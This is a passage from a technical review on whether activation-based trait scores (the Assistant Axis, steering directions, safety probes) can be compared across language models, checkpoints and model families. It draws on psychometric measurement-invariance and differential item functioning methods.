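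| 2 | 0.89 | Below 0.61 | Collective to individual in Qwen and Llama, informal to systematic in Gemma |
| 3 | 0.56 | Near zero | Different in each model |

The models come from three companies, yet they agree closely on the first component. They don't agree on the third, which seems to run from empathetic to blunt in Qwen, from passionate to robotic in Llama, and from solitary to sociable work in Gemma. Comparing the models' scores on it would therefore mean comparing three different traits. Some of the agreement on the first component may also come from giving every model the same questions and role prompts. Any model playing a pirate, for example, uses a lot of pirate vocabulary.

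Repeating the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles again produced a distinctive first component. Traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm were at one end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other.

For measuring individual responses, Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the model's average activation when it behaves normally minus the average of the role vectors. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. They recommend this definition for other models because the first component may not always be about the Assistant. The axis is also reproducible within one model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built it twice from independent runs in Qwen3-32B and got a cosine similarity of 0.969. Building it from Swahili instead of English lowered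 the similarity to 0.378, so the same method can give quite different directions even within one model.

Conversations moved the three models along their axes in similar ways. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas, with another language model as the user. In all three models, scores stayed near the Assistant end during help with coding and writing, and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever of three other models played the user. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis, but predicted little of how far the score moved from the previous turn.

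### Similar structure is compatible with different scales

None of these results puts the models on one scale. Suppose a consultant, a teacher, a poet and a ghost score 2, 1, −1 and −2 in model A, and 20, 15, 5 and 0 in model B. The correlation is 1, because B's scores are exactly 10 + 5 times A's. But a score of 2 is the consultant's score in A and close to the ghost's in B. The correlation ignores both the difference of 10 in the intercepts and the factor of five in the loadings. The role comparison discards this information at an earlier step, since subtracting the mean role vector removes differences in zero point and cosine similarity removes differences in length. In psychometric terms, the role comparison is some evidence for configural invariance on the first component, but no evidence about metric or scalar invariance.

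The models' behavior also suggests that the low end of the axis represents different things in different models. When Lu and colleagues steered away from the Assistant, Qwen often invented a human life story, Gemma preferred nonhuman characters, and Llama split evenly between the two. A low score means "unlike the Assistant" in both Qwen and Gemma, but the alternative persona differs. To keep models near their normal persona, the researchers stopped the projection from falling below a threshold set from each model's own distribution of scores.

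A broader debate about whether models represent the world alike has reached a similar point. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks converge on a common representation as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that part of the evidence came from the size of the models. For two unrelated sets of activations with d₁ and d₂ independent entries of variance one, measured on n texts, the squared covariances between the entries add up to an average of

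d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

rather than zero. Measures built on these covariances therefore report some similarity by chance, and more of it for wider models. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, while a 32-layer and a 48-layer model offer 1,536, so deeper models get more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which text went with which activation, recomputed the reported score many times, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling usually produces. The convergence that global measures had shown between vision and language models largely disappeared, but the overlap in which items are each other's nearest neighbors remained. This overlap can't be chance, because with 1,000 items and ten neighbors each, unrelated models would share only about 1 percent of neighbors. Local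 distances did not show the same convergence. Two models might both place a condolence closer to an apology than to an invoice, but differ in how much closer. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) accepts this result and therefore relies on neighborhood measures.

A high similarity score may also hide differences between models that matter for trait scores. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that common similarity measures are unaffected by rotation, and that those based on canonical correlation are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. For example, stretching activations tenfold along the empathy direction would multiply the loading by ten but leave the canonical correlation scores unchanged.

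### Checkpoints from one training run

Trait scores are easier to compare between models with a common history, because their activations have the same number of entries and training changes them gradually. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior through 17 checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-3-7B. These versions had not been trained to follow instructions, so they were given sentences to continue about a character called Alex, such as what he would do if he found a neighbor's wallet. Directions that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining.

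The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, but they still steered the finished chat model. On the base checkpoints, the real directions worked 3 to 10 times better than random directions and directions from shuffled labels, which had little effect, so an arbitrary direction would not produce the same result.

Their steering formula scales each push by the typical activation length:

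h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where μ is the average activation length at that layer in the model they were steering. With c at 0.5, the push is half as long as a typical activation. Even so, the same c didn't suit every version. In a replication with Apertus-8B, a c of 0.5 for evil made the early checkpoints incoherent, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 0.2 there and 0.5 later. For impoliteness, they raised c from 0.15 in the base model to 0.7 in the chat model. They chose these values to preserve coherence, which means that the differences partly reflect how much disturbance each version tolerates. A fixed fraction of the norm still isn't a fixed dose.

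Their other comparisons make a cosine similarity of 0.3 less alarming. At the final checkpoint, they built three evil directions, one each from dialogues, short stories and descriptions of Alex. No two had a similarity above 0.5, although each steered the model in all three formats. Changing the prompt format therefore moved the direction almost as far as nearly all of pretraining did. Part of the drift during pretraining was in the trait itself. Early in training, the responses used to build the evil direction became more sadistic, and those used for the sycophancy direction became less evasive about problematic views. A rise in the evil score between two checkpoints could therefore reflect either more evil or a different kind of evil.

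Rotation is another possible source of drift. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models with the same architecture but different random starting points compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, and that checkpoints within one run do too. The evidence comes from small models, the largest being Pythia-70m. In OLMo-3, directions from early checkpoints still steer the final model. A large rotation of the whole residual stream would have prevented this, so the checkpoints must share at least some of their coordinates.

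### Base models and their successors

Developers fine-tune a base model for chat, or train it on text from a stronger model, which is called distillation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether a score still works after these changes. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one tuned for chat.

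The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probe's AUROC, between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, rose or fell by no more than 0.027. If each group of prompts formed a round cloud, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction would keep cos θ of the separation between the groups, or 82 to 86 percent in the distilled models, but the probe kept 88 to 98 percent. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The pattern is consistent across four model families but uncertain in most of them individually. The 38 control directions, for things like prompt length, rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

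These angles depend on whether the directions are rescaled first. Tsatsos divided every entry by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing directions, and declined to interpret cosine similarities without this step. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw similarity between the base and distilled directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out, because a few very large entries dominated it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe no such rescaling, so their value of 0.3 may also be sensitive to the choice of prompts.

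Distillation changed the ranking of prompts less than it changed the zero point. Tsatsos also ran the probes on 1,319 harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of them in the base models and 38 to 68 percent in the distilled models. AUROC on this set changed by at most 0.042 after distillation, which suggests that scores for truly harmful requests had risen as well. In the family that reached 68 percent, the base model had flagged at most 42 percent, which is a shift of at least two-thirds of a standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed with the same spread. A comparison of average scores can't show whether the distilled model represents the same requests as more dangerous or the intercept has shifted, because both would raise the scores in the same way.

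Not all training changes a model this much. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined three of the base models and a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with the originals, and AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Because these checkpoints had barely changed, the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

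### Maps between unrelated models

For models from different families, researchers can learn a translation. Both models read the same texts, and a regression finds the matrix M and constant vector b that best predict one model's activations from the other's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma on 12,800 neutral texts, then used them to carry directions for truthfulness and sentiment. A steering direction is a displacement, so it goes through M, and b cancels. A probe turns an activation into a score, so it needs the map that runs the other way. If M′ and b′ predict A's activations from B's, then

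w · h_A ≈ (M′ᵀw) · h_B + w · b′

and M′ᵀw is the probe for model B. (M′ comes from its own regression and is not the inverse of M.)

Across all six ordered pairs of models and both concepts, probes carried from one model to another kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. This somewhat overstates how well the probes transfer, because AUROC changes slowly near its maximum. They kept 65 to 79 percent of the distance between the two groups relative to their spread. Carried steering directions had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own directions.

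The carried directions could steer the target model without resembling its own directions. For sentiment, the directions carried into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, yet steered it about 70 percent as well as Gemma's own did. Xing and colleagues found something similar for emotions in vision-language models. They used maps fitted on images to carry story-based directions between models, and the carried directions steered selectively even though their similarities to the target's own were only 0.18 to 0.29.

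How well a direction transfers between models also varies with what it represents. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that affine maps can carry steering vectors from small models to larger ones. But *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred directions for the language of a reply from a 2-billion to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, and most languages showed either nearly full transfer or almost none. A map that works for empathy might therefore fail for sycophancy, even between two sizes of the same model.

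Rotations are a stricter kind of map because they can't stretch anything. Gabriel and colleagues centered the activations of five models, including one that isn't a transformer (Mamba), and rotated them into a shared space. For each new text, they then compared one model's activations with another model's activations for 32 texts. At the final layer, the nearest match was the right text 91 to 93 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent by chance. At middle layers, accuracy fell to between 26 and 40 percent, compared with 56 to 67 percent for ordinary linear maps. When the space was fitted on prose, matches for mathematical expressions were correct only 30 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

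### What a map preserves about zero and unit

A map seems to let us score Qwen's activations on Llama's scale, which rebuilding the direction could not do. The constant w · b′ would supply the zero point, but in practice researchers discard it. Sadeghi and Becker evaluate probes by AUROC, which a constant doesn't affect, and *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* leaves out the constant where it can. Gabriel and colleagues remove each model's mean before rotating and match texts by cosine similarity, so their accuracy depends on neither the zero point nor the unit. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses rotations to transfer steering vectors between models, but sets a separate step size for each receiving model.

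Keeping the constant would leave a problem with the unit, because regression pulls predictions toward the average. If a map explains a share R² of the variance in Llama's scores, it multiplies a text's distance from the average score by R², on average. With an R² of 0.25, texts that score 4 points above average in Llama get mapped scores that are, on average, only one point above it. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance in activations on neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The share for a single direction could be higher or lower. A researcher could stretch the mapped scores back to the original spread, but this would stretch the errors too.

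Even a perfect map between two models' scores cannot show whether one model consistently represents more of a trait than the other. Suppose Llama represents twice as much empathy as Qwen on every text. A regression on shared texts would learn to double Qwen's scores, and the two models' scores would then match exactly. Fitting the map treats each text as having the same amount of the trait in both models, so it removes any consistent difference between them, including a real one. The map can still reveal texts on which the models disagree more than usual.

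A researcher could compare what two models write more simply by having a third model read both sets of replies, then projecting that model's activations onto one direction. Every reply would then have the same coordinates, zero point and unit, although the third model's activations may reflect a model family's style as well as its empathy. The scores would describe the replies, not the internal states of the models that wrote them.

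### How close is close enough?

The angle θ between two models' directions gives a rough idea of what happens if a researcher scores the newer model with the older model's direction. If a unit of the trait moves activations equally far in both models, the loading on the older direction shrinks to cos θ times its value in the older model.

| Comparison | Cosine similarity of directions | A rise of 5 points would read as | What carried over |
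|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and Tsatsos's reinforcement-learning checkpoints | At least 0.999 | 5.0 | AUROC, within 0.002 |
| Base model and distilled or chat version | 0.82 to 0.96 | 4.1 to 4.8 | AUROC, within 0.027, but not the share of prompts flagged |
| Earliest usable and final OLMo-3 checkpoints | About 0.3 | 1.5 | Steering |
| Different families | Undefined without a map | Unknown | 81 to 91 percent of above-chance AUROC, 44 to 93 percent of steering effect |

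Scores from two models are therefore not necessarily comparable just because the models share a training history. Neighboring checkpoints had similar directions throughout OLMo-3's training, so a fixed direction can reasonably be used to track a trait over short stretches, but it could miss most of a change over the whole run. Rebuilding the direction at each checkpoint would again leave the scores without a common unit.

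For a base model and its successor, the loss of up to a fifth is tolerable for many purposes, but the shift in zero point is a bigger problem. Researchers can at least run both versions on the same ordinary texts to see how far the scores have moved before attributing a difference to the trait. For models from different families, the evidence supports comparing which prompts or characters score high in each model. It doesn't support saying that Llama is ten points more open than Qwen, because that requires a common zero and unit, which neither similar structure nor a successful map between the models provides.

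## How can measurement invariance be tested on projection scores?

To claim that different models' scores share a zero and a unit, researchers would need evidence that each model's scores depend on the trait in the same way. Psychometricians have procedures for testing this in questionnaires, but nobody appears to have published a full invariance analysis of activation projections. Noël comes closest, but tests how consistently different framings rank the models and doesn't estimate intercepts and loadings. The design below is therefore a proposal, though its parts are standard and researchers have already tried most of them on language models' answers.

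### Items, respondents and groups

An invariance test needs several indicators of one trait, many respondents and at least two groups. Projection scores can supply all three:

| | Questionnaire study | Projection study |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One question | One trait direction, built from its own contrast set |
| Respondent | One person | One persona or system-prompt condition |
| Item score | The person's answer | Average projection of that condition's replies onto that direction |
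| Group | Country or sex, for example | Language model, or a context such as late turns |

Researchers need at least four directions to check whether a single trait explains the scores. With three, the factor model has as many adjustable values as there are variances and covariances to explain, so it fits almost any data.

The directions should also share as little as possible apart from the trait. Of the variance among Noël's 36 directions, 27.3 percent was common to all of them, 39.9 percent came from the evaluation framing and 31.5 percent from the deployment framing. Scores on two directions that share a framing would correlate partly because of it, and a factor analysis could attribute that correlation to the trait. Six directions that use each framing once would make better items than all 36.

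The respondents need to differ in the trait, and the prompts from Hsu and colleagues could supply such respondents. They put the questionnaire answers of 272 real students into prompts, one student per prompt, and fitted directions that predict the students' scores from the model's activations. But those scores describe the student in the prompt, and the model may not behave like that student. For an invariance test, each model would have to write replies as the student, and researchers would have to rate how strongly the replies show the trait.

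Raw scores also need a rough common scale before the analysis, because activation vectors can be thousands of times longer in one model than in another. Standardizing each model's scores within the data under test would set every model's average to zero and erase the difference researchers want to study. They can instead standardize each model's scores using the mean and spread of its scores on a separate reference set of ordinary texts. This assumes that the trait has the same mean and spread across those texts in both models.

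### Counting the respondents

It is easy to run a persona 30 times and count 30 respondents. If the runs resemble each other, they add little information. For m runs of each persona, n runs in total and a correlation of r between runs of the same persona, the effective sample size is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Fifty personas with 30 runs each give 1,500 rows of data, but if r is 0.9 they are worth only about 55 independent respondents.

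In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had each of 25 models answer 300 questions about its own behavior 30 times. The factor analysis used the first 15 runs and gave each a weight of 1/15, so that each model counted once. Shared questions or tasks can also create dependence. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), which compares language models' answers under different personas, computes an interval by resampling both the personas and the questions, because matched prompts share both. Analyses of projection scores need to account for dependence in the same way.

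The small number of model families is harder to fix. A test can establish whether scores are comparable between one Llama model and one Qwen model, but ten models from three families provide little evidence about families in general. Contreras repeated the factor analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. Most of the structure stayed the same, but without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.611, where 0.95 or more would indicate equivalence.

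### Multi-group factor analysis

In the standard test, researchers fit the linear factor model to all groups at once. They start with the configural version, then require equal loadings (metric) and finally equal intercepts too (scalar). If a constraint is wrong, the fit gets worse.

The traditional measure of fit is a chi-square statistic, which becomes more sensitive as the sample grows. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) gives an example with six questions, 4,649 boys and 4,842 girls. Forcing equal loadings raised chi-square by 13.5, and forcing equal intercepts raised it by another 146.0. Both increases were statistically significant. With a tenth of the sample, the same difference in loadings would have raised chi-square by only about 5, which is not significant with four degrees of freedom.

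Researchers therefore also look at the change in the comparative fit index:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ₀² − df₀)

Here df is the degrees of freedom, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline in which the items are unrelated to each other. A CFI of 1 means a perfect fit. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* summarizes the usual rule of thumb, which comes from simulations by Chen. In samples above 300, researchers reject equal loadings if CFI falls by more than 0.01 and either RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 or SRMR rises by more than 0.03. The CFI limit is the same for intercepts. In the comparison of boys and girls, CFI fell by only 0.0003 and 0.0042, so the questionnaire passes despite the significant chi-square tests.

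*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) uses the procedure to compare men and women simulated by a language model. CFI was 0.954 with no constraints, 0.953 with equal loadings and 0.932 with equal intercepts. By this rule, the loadings pass easily but the intercepts fail by a wide margin, so the simulated men's and women's averages are not comparable.

Little evidence supports the cutoffs. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* notes that few simulation studies have produced any, and that none of those examined more than two groups. *A comprehensive re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of the Kaufman survey* found no consensus on the criteria, with some researchers accepting a fall in CFI of up to 0.02. A change in CFI also doesn't show how far off the group averages are, which someone comparing two models needs to know.

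The cutoffs are of little use if even the configural version fits badly. Contreras's questionnaire had reliabilities of at least 0.93, but its CFI was 0.528 in a strict factor model and 0.646 in a looser one. A fall of less than 0.01 from either value would not show that the factor model describes either group. Trait directions could have the same problem, since activations from texts that differ in length, topic and tone will give scores that correlate for many reasons besides the trait.

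*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects this approach, calling factor analysis of model-generated personality data "both trivial and irrelevant" as an indicator of what a model can do. Its main argument is that invariance often fails between human populations, so it would be odd to demand it of simulated ones. That is a good reason not to treat invariance as proof of a humanlike personality, but averages are still hard to compare when invariance fails, for humans as well as models. The paper also argues that fit depends heavily on the population, which matters even more here because researchers choose the personas. A set of extremely sycophantic and extremely blunt personas would make scores on almost any two sycophancy directions correlate strongly.

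### One shifted direction out of four

Suppose models A and B are equally sycophantic, and researchers score both on four equally weighted directions, each with a loading of 1. B scores 0.8 higher than A on the third direction and the same on the other three. Perhaps the sycophantic replies used to compute the third direction were unusually long, and B writes long replies. B's average over the four directions is then 0.8/4 = 0.2 higher, so B looks more sycophantic.

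Scalar invariance fails here, but researchers can still compare the models under partial invariance. They let the third direction's intercept differ between models and keep each of the other three intercepts equal across models. The estimated difference in sycophancy is then zero.

Researchers first have to find the shifted direction. They usually start with all intercepts and loadings constrained to be equal across groups, free the intercept or loading whose constraint worsens the fit most, refit, and repeat. Lai (2021) warns that this takes many rounds and can mistake chance differences for real ones. With four intercepts and four loadings to test at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third if the tests are independent. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *What to do when scalar invariance fails*, call scalar invariance "an unachievable ideal" and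 also question the stepwise search.

They recommend extending a method known as alignment, which has nothing to do with AI alignment. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) describe it in *IRT studies of many groups*. It starts from the configural version, with a trait mean of zero and a variance of one in every group. For any other mean α and variance ψ that researchers might assign to a group, there are intercepts and loadings that fit the data exactly as well:

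λ = λ₀ / √ψ

ν = ν₀ − αλ₀ / √ψ

Here λ₀ and ν₀ are the loading and intercept from the configural version. Alignment selects the means and variances that minimize the total difference in intercepts and loadings between groups. Each difference adds roughly the square root of its size to the total, so one large difference adds less than several medium ones.

The next table applies this to the example, assuming that all loadings are equal and that the penalty for each intercept difference is exactly its square root. Each row is a trait difference that researchers might assume between B and A, and the columns give the total penalty for the intercept differences that remain.

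| Assumed trait difference | Cost if one direction has shifted by 0.8 | Cost if three directions have shifted by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 2.68 |
| 0.2 | 2.12 | 2.77 |
| 0.8 | 2.68 | 0.89 |

If one direction has shifted, the loss is lowest at a trait difference of zero, which is correct. If three have shifted by the same amount, the loss is lowest at 0.8, and the method would show a large difference in sycophancy between two equally sycophantic models. Muthén and Asparouhov describe this failure: when most items shift together, the method classifies them as invariant and the rest as non-invariant.

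As a rough rule, they consider the results trustworthy when no more than 25 percent of the intercepts and loadings differ. They tested 17 civics questions in 14 countries and two survey years, and found that 33 percent of the thresholds (the equivalent of intercepts for right-or-wrong answers) and 11 percent of the loadings differed. The average is 22 percent, just under the 25 percent limit. A further simulation based on these estimates recovered the country averages well.

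Alignment also needs enough respondents. Based on simulations, *Investigating the Applicability of Alignment* (Wen and Hu, 2022) found that 150 to 250 per group were enough when nothing differed between groups, but recommends 350 when some items differ and there are only a few groups. For projections, that means about 350 distinct personas per model, since repeated runs of one persona don't each count as a full respondent.

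### When every direction shifts

The three-direction case is a mild version of the problem in Bratt's survey data, where a change in interview method looked like a drop in trust. If B has δ more of the trait than A, its expected score on direction j is λⱼδ higher. Intercepts that are higher by the same amounts have the same effect, so projections alone can't separate a trait difference from an intercept difference.

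To compare groups, psychometricians use anchor items, which they assume work the same way in every group. Zheng (2026) explains in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* that without at least one such item, differences in the trait cannot be separated from shifts in the items. The study examines an authoritarianism scale built from four survey questions about raising children. Black Americans score higher on it than white Americans, although they hold more egalitarian views on policy. Allowing some items to work differently in the two groups narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

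Zheng chose the anchors by testing which items behaved alike in both groups, so the choice depends on the same survey answers being compared. If respect for elders and obedience both meant something different in one group, and the other two items were affected similarly, the test wouldn't reveal it. Finding anchors for projections is harder, because two separately trained models share no coordinates and no direction obviously works the same way in both.

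*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* gives a real example of this ambiguity. The study projected the default state of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages onto the English Assistant Axis. Only the English state was above the threshold that Lu and colleagues had set from English data, and languages with a smaller share of web pages generally scored lower. The study suggests that the model is closer to role-playing in the other 30 languages, which fits earlier findings that models comply with more harmful requests in languages with little training data. But changing the language could also move activations along the axis without making the model any less of an assistant.

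Deciding between these explanations takes evidence from outside the projections. The obvious candidate is what the model writes.

### Testing one direction at a time

If researchers have an outside measure of the trait, they can test each direction for DIF by comparing replies with the same trait level. The oldest common method, Mantel-Haenszel, is for items with two outcomes, so it suits a monitor that either flags a reply or lets it pass. Researchers sort the replies into bands by trait level and count the outcomes in each band. In this invented example, a judge model has rated 200 replies for sycophancy:

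| Judge score | A: flagged | A: passed | B: flagged | B: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 60 to 80 | 30 | 20 | 39 | 11 |

The method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(b₁a₀/n) / Σ(b₀a₁/n)

where a₁ and a₀ are the numbers of A's replies that the monitor flags and passes, b₁ and b₀ are the same for B, and n is the number of replies in the band. The result is (9 + 7.8)/(4 + 3.3) = 2.3. At the same level of judged sycophancy, the odds of a flag are 2.3 times as high for B. Without DIF the ratio would be about 1. It can also be near 1 if B gets more flags in one band and fewer in another, so the method can miss non-uniform DIF.

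Logistic regression can detect both kinds. It predicts the log-odds of a flag from the trait level, the group and the product of the two. Projection scores are continuous, so there is no need to reduce them to flags, and ordinary regression will do:

y = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃θg

Here y is the score on one direction, θ is the trait level from the outside measure, and g is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. β₀ and β₁ are A's intercept and loading in the factor model, β₂ is how much higher B's intercept is, and β₃ is how much larger its loading is. A nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF, and if β₃ is zero, β₂ is the size of any uniform DIF.

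When β₃ is not zero, β₂ is the gap only at θ = 0. If every reply has a judge score between 40 and 80, no reply is at that level of the trait. Subtracting 60 from the judge scores before fitting the model makes β₂ the gap in the middle of that range.

The two groups also have to overlap in the trait. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) tested exam questions for DIF between students above and below the median estimated ability. The groups had no ability levels in common, so the regression had to extrapolate. For one question, it estimated a difference of 76.61 log-odds, or odds about 10³³ times as high, which almost certainly means the estimation failed. The regression would have the same problem if one language model's replies all had judge scores above 60 and the other's were all below.

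What happens without an outside measure? Researchers often match respondents on their average over all the items. In the example with one shifted direction, B's average is 0.2 too high, so a reply from B gets matched with a reply from A that is really 0.2 more sycophantic:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, matched on the average of all four | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
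| Gap, matched on the average without direction 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Gap, matched on an accurate outside measure | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |

At first, all four directions seem to have DIF. Dropping the direction with the largest gap and matching again, which psychometricians call purification, gives the right answer here. If three of the four directions had shifted, the one that hadn't would show the largest gap, −0.6, and purification would drop it. An accurate outside measure would still identify the three that shifted.

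### Judged behavior as the outside measure

Judge scores are the most practical outside measure, but random error in them can create DIF where there is none. Suppose the judge's ratings have reliability ρ, and the two models really do differ in the trait, with averages of μ_A and μ_B. A reply with a high rating probably got some of it by luck, so its true trait level is likely to be closer to its own model's average. Matching replies on their ratings then leaves a false gap of

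λ(1 − ρ)(μ_B − μ_A)

If the loading is 0.05 points per judge point, the true averages are 40 and 60, and the reliability is 0.7, the false gap is 0.05 × (1 − 0.7) × 20 = 0.3. Averaging four independent ratings of each reply would raise the reliability to about 0.9 and reduce the gap to 0.1. Researchers can instead include the judge scores in the factor model as another indicator with its own error.

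More ratings from one judge won't remove a consistent bias in that judge. The bias is especially hard to detect if it also affects the directions. For example, a judge that favors long replies will have selected long replies for the contrast sets. If one model writes longer replies, both its projections and its judge scores rise, so the regression doesn't reveal the bias.

To measure how large such problems can be, Contreras collected 2,500 replies from the 25 models. Three language models acted as judges and rated every reply, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Across the five traits in the questionnaire, human and judge ratings of the models correlated at 0.51 on average, so the judges' ratings are informative but far from interchangeable with people's.

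A questionnaire that the model answers about itself would be an easier outside measure to collect, but Contreras's results are a strong argument against using one. The models' descriptions of themselves were consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of their behavior was only 0.09 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40. For guardedness, which human raters assessed most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

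Models' self-descriptions and judges' ratings can also agree with each other while both differ from human judgment. On responsiveness, a broad factor for engaged and well-structured help, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for multiple tests), and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. Controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the correlation between self-descriptions and judges' ratings, so researchers can't rely on these controls to correct a judge's ratings. Human ratings of a few hundred replies are a better safeguard.

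A more basic limitation of matching on behavior is that it measures the trait only as it appears in the reply. If a model represents a sycophantic answer internally but writes a frank one, the projection may be right, yet the test would count the discrepancy as DIF.

### Item tests on benchmarks

Researchers have run DIF tests on language models' benchmark answers, treating each model as a respondent and each question as an item. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared translations of the same questions, with each language as a group. About 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered math problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and knowledge questions in seven (Global MMLU).

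For each language, they fitted a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a language model's ability and a question's difficulty. To put the difficulties on one scale, they used as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. On average, 48.3 percent of the other MGSM questions and 31.8 percent of the other MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. Swahili had the highest rates, at 63 percent on MGSM (tied with Telugu) and 69 percent on MMLU. The significant differences were also large, changing the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points.

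The anchors are chosen using the same answers as the rest of the analysis. If translation into Swahili made every question harder to understand, including the anchors, the analysis would count that as lower ability in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues also tested only for shifts in difficulty. They could not find anchors for how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones (the counterpart of a loading), because this varied too much between languages.

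The closest parallel to testing projections between Llama and Qwen is *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), which used model families as groups. Zheng and Yang split the models by the account that had uploaded them. With models from half of the accounts, they estimated each question's DIF, or how much it favored one of five families after adjusting for ability. They then rescored models from the other accounts on the half of the questions with the least DIF, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They also drew 1,000 random subsets with the same mix to see how much of any change came from having fewer questions.

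The overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. Close comparisons were much less stable. Among pairs from different families whose scores were within one percentage point, the order reversed this often:

| Benchmark | Low-DIF questions | Random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
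| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Without the random subsets for comparison, WinoGrande would look as sensitive to DIF as HellaSwag. In the other four benchmarks, differences between families explain only part of the excess reversals, because pairs within the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than with random questions. No family gained consistently across benchmarks.

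Zheng and Yang don't recommend deleting the flagged questions, and an audit of the questions' content found no clear reason why they favored certain families. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) suggests a possible explanation from human testing. Across 42,180 school exam questions, many of the words associated with DIF belonged to small topics that the exam was meant to cover. Similarly, a sycophancy direction with DIF might capture flattery while the others capture agreement with false claims. Dropping that direction would make the models look more comparable by excluding flattery from the score.

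Both studies compare groups that the researchers named in advance. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, look for patterns without naming any groups. They place models and questions on a common map and predict correct answers by

log-odds = θₘ + βᵢ − distance(m, i)

where θₘ is model m's overall performance and βᵢ is how easy question i is. A model does better than its overall performance implies on questions close to it. They fitted this to 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, and found that neighboring questions often had the same correct answer. In one task about who is lying, a model called BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong.

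They then estimated how much such answer patterns contributed to each model's score. One Phi model and one DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers in total. Removing the estimated contribution moved Phi from rank 396 to 814 and DeepSeek from 344 to 97. These are extreme cases; the median model moved 61 places.

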